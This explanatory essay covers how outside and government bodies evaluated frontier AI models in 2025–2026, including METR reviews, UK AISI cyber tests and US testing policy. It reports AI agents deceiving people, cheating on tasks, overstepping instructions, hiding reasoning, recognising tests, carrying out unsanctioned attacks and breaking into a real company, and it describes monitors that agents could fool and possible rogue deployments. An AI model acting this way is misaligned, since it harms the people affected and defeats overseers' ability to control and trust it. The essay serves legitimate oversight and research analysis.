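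An evaluator working without the developer's help may not have even AL1 access to information. It has only what the developer has published about training data, internal tests and safeguards. For its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen, METR did not have answers comparable to those OpenAI gave it about GPT-5. The evaluator may also format its instructions in a way the model handles badly, a mistake the developer's engineers could often spot in minutes.

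The other disadvantage is that testing a model after its release can't inform the decision to release it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and METR's report came out about six weeks later. By then, people all over the world had copies, so if METR had found a serious danger, DeepSeek could have changed its next model but not recalled R1. Such tests can still warn governments and users, and track how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

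CAISI also has an interest in the results when it tests a rival country's models without their developers' help, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has a stake in the success of American companies. That doesn't make its results wrong, and other laboratories can repeat the tests if the models' weights are open. They can't do this for most results on unreleased American models.

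Outsiders can also examine a company's published reasoning. Reviewers went step by step through Google DeepMind's public argument that a model was not capable of scheming, and found substantial new concerns that limited what the argument could support. Their recommendations included a list of information that developers should provide to make such reviews possible.

### What METR's list can and cannot show

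In late November 2026, METR's list of model evaluations had 15 entries. Twelve were partnerships with a developer, and all concerned models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Seven covered only OpenAI's models, three only Anthropic's, and two both companies'. The other three entries were the reports on Chinese models.

A model's absence from METR's list does not mean that its developer denied METR access. xAI gave METR access, and Google and Meta took part in METR's study of internal models, which METR lists separately. The list is incomplete even for Anthropic, since it omits METR's work on Mythos 5.1.

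The list includes METR's own public accounts of a series of OpenAI models since 2024, but no comparable series for Gemini, Muse or Grok. The public learned of Apollo's finding on Muse Spark through Meta's report.

### The developers side by side

The table below gives one model for each developer where there is something to report. "Not disclosed" means that the Future of Life Institute found no public information on the point, or that the company mentioned outside testing but withheld this detail. "Not done" marks tests that the evaluator has said it did not run. A dash implies neither. Evaluators rarely say that they did not run a test, and developers rarely make admissions like Google's about when UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro.

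OpenAI's entry comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute tested whether the models could find their own way into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The entries for xAI and the Chinese companies date from 2025, and at least xAI has released newer models since.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Access | Public findings | Not done |
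|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR, Frontier Design | METR: API for 10 business days | METR's summary on AI research | Alignment assessment by METR |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | UK AISI | Cyber safeguards off | UK AISI's own report on network attacks | The same UK AISI tests with safeguards on |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | — | — | Report has sections on outside tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | — |
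| Meta, Muse Spark (April 2026) | Apollo Research | Version from shortly before launch | Highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed | — |
| xAI, Grok 4 (July 2025) | Not disclosed | Up to more than 5 weeks; no safety training or filters, according to xAI | — | — |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 (2025) | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | No safety training or filters; no limit on prompts, according to Z.ai | — | — |
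| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | Not disclosed by DeepSeek; METR tested it independently | Not disclosed by DeepSeek; public weights | METR's own report | — |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max (2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | — |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Moonshot | — | — | — | — |

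## Government testing in Britain and the United States, 2025 to 2026

UK AISI and CAISI appear in developers' system cards alongside METR, Apollo Research and other private evaluators, and they run many of the same kinds of test. Because they are part of government, they can use secret information and government experts that private evaluators can't. They also answer to politicians, and ministers in both countries changed the institutes' names and remits in 2025. In September 2026, the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them.

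### What a government can add

A government institute can test models against secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, which officials can't simply pass to a nonprofit. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from across the US government can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. UK AISI consults the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, when it builds simulated networks for models to attack.

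Government evaluators can also quickly reach people who can act on their findings. When UK AISI reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network, the NCSC responded by telling organizations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that the risks they faced had changed. A private evaluator could have published the same result but could not have issued official advice to every organization in the country.

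Neither institute can require a developer to provide a model for testing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that leading companies have voluntarily let UK AISI test their models before release. British law gives the institute no power to demand access. This matters more for Britain than for the United States, because most of the companies Britain depends on are American and must put good relations with their own government first.

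Tests run by governments can also be unsafe. On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to see what they could do. It published a technical report on the incident and, on October 1, described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Several developers had similar incidents in their own tests, but an evaluator that asks companies for models without safeguards has to be able to contain them.

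### New names and remits in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute later called this "a clearer, more focused remit".

UK AISI's work seems to have changed less than its new name suggests. It still tests whether models would sabotage safety research and how easily a monitor could catch them misbehaving, as it did for GPT-5.6. Those tests are about whether people can keep control of AI systems, which was a central concern when the institute had "safety" in its name.

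The American institute dropped the word "Safety" from its name that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's core job of testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks had stayed largely the same.

Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. NIST says CAISI's agreements with companies are now also meant to give the government a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition". In 2024, NIST had described their purpose as research on measuring and reducing risks. The tests of Chinese models fit the newer aim.

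CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its work. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director in 2026 and held the post for four days before Chris Fall took over. Tom's Hardware reported that Burns had been pushed out. An institute that can lose its director that quickly may find it hard to publish findings that embarrass the administration, though there is no public evidence that CAISI has suppressed any.

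### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson said those two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios saw the expansion as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

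The announcement covers some of the seven questions from the first section and leaves out others.

| Term | What NIST announced |
|---|---|
| Companies | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Stage | Before public release, with further assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Testers | CAISI, with evaluators from other parts of government |
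| Setting | Can include classified environments |
| Information | General "information-sharing"; no list of documents or model internals |
| Minimum testing time | None announced |
| Publication | No terms announced |

Microsoft and xAI had disclosed very little about outside testing, and the announcement was the clearest public sign yet that a named outside body would test their models before release. The announcement did not include Meta or Amazon.

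The term on safeguards is useful but vague. NIST did not say whether "removed" means that a company only switches off its filters or also retrains the model to stop refusing requests. If only the filters are off, the model may still refuse. The word "frequently" also means that some developers may not supply a version with safeguards removed at all.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That is encouraging if, as METR worries, a dangerous model is already a risk while a company is using it internally. But NIST didn't break the evaluations down by company or model, or say how many led to changes. It described "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, so CAISI presumably tells developers what it finds.

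The missing publication terms are the largest gap. METR tells its readers that OpenAI has the legal right to block certain conclusions, so they can discount its reports accordingly. Readers have no such warning about CAISI, so they can't tell how to interpret CAISI's absence from a document such as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* describes developers of the most powerful models as "invited, but not required" to let the government review them. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or approval.

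The process has four steps, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* sets out most clearly:

1. Government agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how good models are at cyberattacks. The National Security Agency sets the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Tom's Hardware.
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model reaches that level.
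3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early.

Some coverage was less precise about the timing. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) described the access as coming 30 days before public release. In Taft's account, the period ends when the model is released to partners, so the government could have it considerably more than 30 days before the public does.

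Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just enough to meet the 20-day yardstick. But thirty days is the maximum, and a developer that offered three days would still be taking part.

The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, but CAISI's agreements are broader. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected that reviews under the order might build on CAISI's existing work, which includes biological and chemical risks.

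White House officials also told companies that they planned to review only "closed" models, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. This choice is odd because a review before release is worth more for open models, which a company can't recall. The best argument for excluding them is that closed models have usually been more capable, but the gap is not always large. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 matched or beat Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

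On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework that the order called for. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that it did not release the document, the measures it would use, or the date when companies would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September. The government could have published basic rules, such as who takes part, for how long, and what happens after a bad result, without revealing the test questions.

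It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Next Web argued that a later scheme, Gold Eagle, turned the request for early access into something closer to a condition of release. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objected that Chinese developers would not follow American rules and that this was "how you lose the AI race".

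Earlier in 2026, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Stan's summary of Bloomberg reporting. AI companies therefore have good reason to treat government requests as instructions.

### The dispute over who tests first

On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also been involved in the GPT-5.6 request. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

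The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Stan reports that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. But Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had announced as available only to a set of US organizations. It said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, who runs UK AISI, acknowledged that the institute had not had access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,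 Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes findings from METR, a private American nonprofit that got to test the model beforehand. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test it beforehand, although it belongs to the government of a close American ally and has a far larger budget than METR and help from the NCSC.

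There is a reasonable case for letting a country's own agencies test a model first. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may find them in American government systems, and officials would want to fix those before more people have the model. This justifies a head start of days or weeks at most, and only if UK AISI is a plausible source of leaks. The head start also leaves less time for other evaluators, who already have very little. If the American review takes most of the period before launch, the British institute may have to test a model that is already on sale, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

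Some British testing went ahead that month despite the request. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published four days after Politico's story, describes tests the institute ran on OpenAI's model before its public release. American agencies may have tested the model before AISI did, in which case OpenAI could have followed the policy and still shared the model with Britain.

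On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), carrying a Reuters story, said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. By November 10, UK AISI was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra. This fits the Telegraph's account for OpenAI but doesn't show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its models.

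The reversal came less than three weeks after Politico's story, and no law changed in that time. Britain had built what Bloomberg described as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but that body's access still depended on a decision in Washington.

### What the two institutes publish

UK AISI publishes a good deal under its own name, including findings that developers would probably prefer to keep quiet. In September, for example, it published a post on GPT-6 Astra with a separate technical report. The institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned test, as several AI systems had recently done in real incidents. It used other language models to simulate the computer systems under attack, so nothing the model did could reach a real one, and it turned off the filters that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more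 often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

A simulation like this shows what a model tries to do, but it is weaker evidence of how often the same thing would happen in real use, where filters are on and the environment may look different to the model. The comparison between the three models is more informative.

The AI Security Institute also retests models. In May 2026 it reported that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had solved one of the institute's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Results for a named model can therefore go out of date without the name changing, and a system card that reports only one round of testing would not show this.

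CAISI has published much less about American models. Its 2024 reports with UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 described tasks, scores and limitations in detail. Since then, readers have mostly had to rely on developers' accounts of its work, or on totals like the 40 evaluations. It has disclosed more about Chinese models, whose developers have no confidentiality agreement with it.

Some of this secrecy comes from the classified knowledge that makes CAISI valuable. If it uses such knowledge to test a model on weapons, it may be unable to publish even the questions. That can't explain all of the difference between CAISI and UK AISI, because UK AISI also works with intelligence and security officials and still publishes success rates, test conditions and caveats without giving attackers instructions. CAISI could do the same for at least some of its cyber tests.

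### The Zero Energy report

UK AISI's report of December 1, 2026 shows what a government evaluator can do and how much it can disclose. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute worked with the security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

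UK AISI's earlier test networks were small and weakly defended, and each had a way in that the designers had planted for models to find. No model had completed one until April, when Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones". Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted way in, so a model had to find a weakness the designers did not know about.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
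|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. De Zoete wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The samples are small, but the results are lopsided enough to be convincing. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because it excludes unfinished runs, some of which might have failed.

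The institute had the unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from November 10 to 13, a fifth of the 20-day yardstick. In this case the short period hardly weakens the conclusion, because the model succeeded.

The stated caveats concern how far the result applies to the real world. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not reflect what an ordinary user could do. The network had no active defenders, who might have noticed and shut out the intruder in a real company. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than UK AISI intended. An attacker without that extra access would face a harder task, but the headline success rates don't show how much harder.

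When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, about two weeks before the report came out, it had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. UK AISI said its results supported this rating for both Astra models. That is a more direct endorsement than METR gave OpenAI's self-improvement rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, because UK AISI, unlike METR, addressed the same threshold as OpenAI.

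The agreement is also useful because OpenAI might want to play down a danger that would delay a launch, or to exaggerate it, since a reputation for extraordinary hacking ability can attract customers and investors. An institute with no product to sell is a better judge of whether the rating is exaggerated.

UK AISI did not endorse the decision to release the model. Once a developer accepts that a model is this dangerous without its safeguards, the case for releasing it depends on how well those safeguards work, and Zero Energy did not test them. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, and an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI has further protections, including monitoring and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. UK AISI had broken the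 safeguards on GPT-5.6 in every round of testing that summer, so a similar published test of the Astra models would be better evidence of the risk to the public than another successful break-in with the safeguards off.

Zero Energy has also lost much of its value for comparing the strongest models. If every new model solves it every time, it will distinguish them only by speed and cost. UK AISI could need months to build a harder network. Zero Energy may still be useful for comparing companies. UK AISI expects to test other developers' models, but its December report covers only OpenAI's, so it doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini could do as well.

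## From testing models to reviewing companies' risk claims, October 2025 to October 2026

A test such as Zero Energy shows what a model can do when told to break into a network, but not whether a company can safely let that model write code on its own computers all day. From late 2025, METR in particular put more of its effort into the second kind of question. It began reviewing companies' written arguments that their models pose little risk, and then examined how four companies were using AI internally.

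### Why tests before release were not enough

Before METR complained that its tests of GPT-5 came too late, it had already argued, in January 2025, that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

*Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives three reasons for looking inside companies. First, whether an AI agent can do harm depends partly on its opportunities, such as what permissions it has and how closely it is watched, and a test of the model alone can't measure those. Second, these opportunities mattered less before 2026, because agents were too unreliable to make much use of them. Third, Wiblin reads the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU as applying only once a company sells a model to the public, and a company may use a much stronger model only internally.

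A test score also supports only part of a safety argument. A company whose model almost never misbehaves in tests might conclude that the model is unlikely to sabotage the company's work. That conclusion follows only if the model would behave the same way when nothing indicated that it was being tested, the tests covered the kinds of sabotage that matter, and staff or monitoring software would catch the rare failures. The company holds most of the evidence on these points. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it left out the general risk of sabotage inside OpenAI, which it had covered for GPT-5. METR said it had found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and that a convincing assessment might need much deeper engagement with the developer.

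### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

The simplest kind of review covers a company's experiments. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for download, it fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking to test whether someone with harmful aims could bring it to the "High" capability level in the company's Preparedness Framework. METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. It asked only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

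METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Two of the six concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so the result on that test could decide whether a model counted as High.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA | Fixed problems that had inflated scores, and reran all the models |
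| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols in which o3 had planted errors |
| Show how scores rise with more computing per answer | Did so for one test |
| State what computing power, expertise and data an attacker would have | Defined this in the published paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
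| Give clear criteria for "High" capability | Did not publish any |

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered the last urgent one only partly addressed. OpenAI first told METR that it decides on the High level through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

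According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. METR had helped improve the measurements, but only OpenAI knew what score would have counted as too dangerous. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, saying that drafts are confidential. The reference was in METR's discussion of how OpenAI responded on the criteria, the point on which OpenAI had been least open.

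### How a review of a risk report works

In a risk report, a company gives its full argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic published a pilot version on October 28, 2025, as practice for obligations it might later face under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and a review by METR at the same time.

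The argument covered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company. It relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

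METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in detail. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report with the proposed redactions marked. It later shared the draft internal review and let METR talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could look for discrepancies. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers. By publication, METR had conducted only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check, but the method is good because METR previously had to take answers to such checklists on trust.

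The most useful exchange was about the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on it. METR asked for details because such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR would have been unlikely to discover this by prompting the model.

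For each major claim, METR asked whether the company had presented enough evidence, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, reserving "critical" for those that would probably change the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and six significant objections. After METR and the company revised their documents, nine minor and three significant objections remained, and none was critical.

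METR also reviewed what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced commercial secrecy fairly against public knowledge, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in the public text. METR thought they were justified but recommended that Anthropic summarize what it had removed about the differences in capability between models. Anthropic then added a description of the evidence it had shared. That evidence included an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4, which METR could not verify directly.

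METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model would struggle to conceal its motives without planning the concealment in writing. METR thought that training might make concealment a kind of habit that needs no written plan, and that Opus 4 might recognise a test without mentioning it. It considered serious misalignment of this kind unlikely, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that weakens as new models become more capable.

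Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and changed nothing. But in a review of this kind, the company chooses the argument and METR criticises it, so a danger that neither thinks of goes unexamined.

### Three reviews in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and sent METR a sabotage risk report on the model six days later, too late for METR's review to influence the release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published on March 12, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was more critical of the argument than the first review.

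METR's first major objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not have been sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 could probably recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR had also found 19 runs in which it cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the methods used for the two models were not identical. Anthropic's tests had missed this cheating, so they might also have missed worse misbehaviour. METR's verdict was "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

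The second objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had initially said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them. Even without pressure, the opinions of 16 people at the company that built the model are a weak basis for ruling out a dangerous ability.

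METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led it to drop or downgrade an objection. Readers can see that METR changed its position but mostly can't see the evidence. Not all of the private answers favoured Anthropic. In one, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

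Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's draft review, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended reading the review of the original, which shows what Anthropic had argued before METR intervened.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review altogether but did not use it. METR reported only one change for confidentiality, which reworded a description of how training had changed between the two models. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

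In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's broader February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. For the first time, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence again included a staff survey. METR criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that the argument left out the possibility that AI could dangerously speed up research long before it automated all of it.

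METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field since its release. It probably would have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found the support for that conclusion inadequate, even after taking account of changes Anthropic planned to make.

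In both reviews, METR's agreement depended partly on what happened after the model's release. In March it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence is not available for a model that only the company's staff can use.

This became a practical problem with Anthropic's next report, a 186-page document published on August 14. In it, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. The argument was much more elaborate than before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment alone,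 and treats misalignment the company knows about separately from severe misalignment it may have missed.

METR reviewed that section on October 20, with less information than before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review but did neither, and its feedback changed none of the conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents the review as METR questioning the report's methodology.

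The reviewers expected different terms in future. METR had much deeper access for two reviews it published on November 5, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

A reviewer of a risk report can only respond to the case a company has made. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to regularly make its own assessment of the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole. It would combine the results into public reports on the industry.

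Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published the results in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies also supplied a wide range of non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

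METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report, an improvement on METR's terms for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

In the pilot, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

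On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as the agents could easily check their progress. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth, and predicting what an opponent would do.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. On one hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, according to the METR passage that 80,000 Hours quotes. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The most likely motive was therefore fairly mundane, in that an agent that has run out of computing credit might take more to complete its assignment.

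On opportunity, METR concluded that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that its quality varied and that an agent could disable or fool it. The companies' information about how they had built their models showed that none of their most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, which an evaluator with only black-box access could not have established. Reading the chain of thought is therefore a reasonable way to catch a model that is planning something complicated.

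METR concluded overall that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so the reassuring part of its conclusion may have been out of date by the summer.

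METR was frank about the weaknesses of the arrangement:

- Any company could leave without METR saying so, at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and then dropped out.
- Companies could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without any notice.
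- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of little use to anyone who wants to know which of them has the worst problem.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions.

METR said it depends on good working relationships with companies. A reader commenting on its summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

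These concessions probably did little to weaken the main conclusion, which applied to all four companies and which none of them would have chosen for publicity. The concessions did more to limit the detail the public received. A company with unusually poor safeguards could take part, approve some general statements, and appear in the report as one of the four companies.

METR employees have also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside each company, and found new vulnerabilities at both.

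### Investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, METR said on July 28 that a thorough outside investigation of such an incident would need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data for similar incidents, and the ability to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour.

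The next day, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI that gave it part of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They could not run the internal model that had done most of the hacking, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and they could not directly access data on OpenAI's systems.

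The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the hacking test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what fell outside the agreement, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were.

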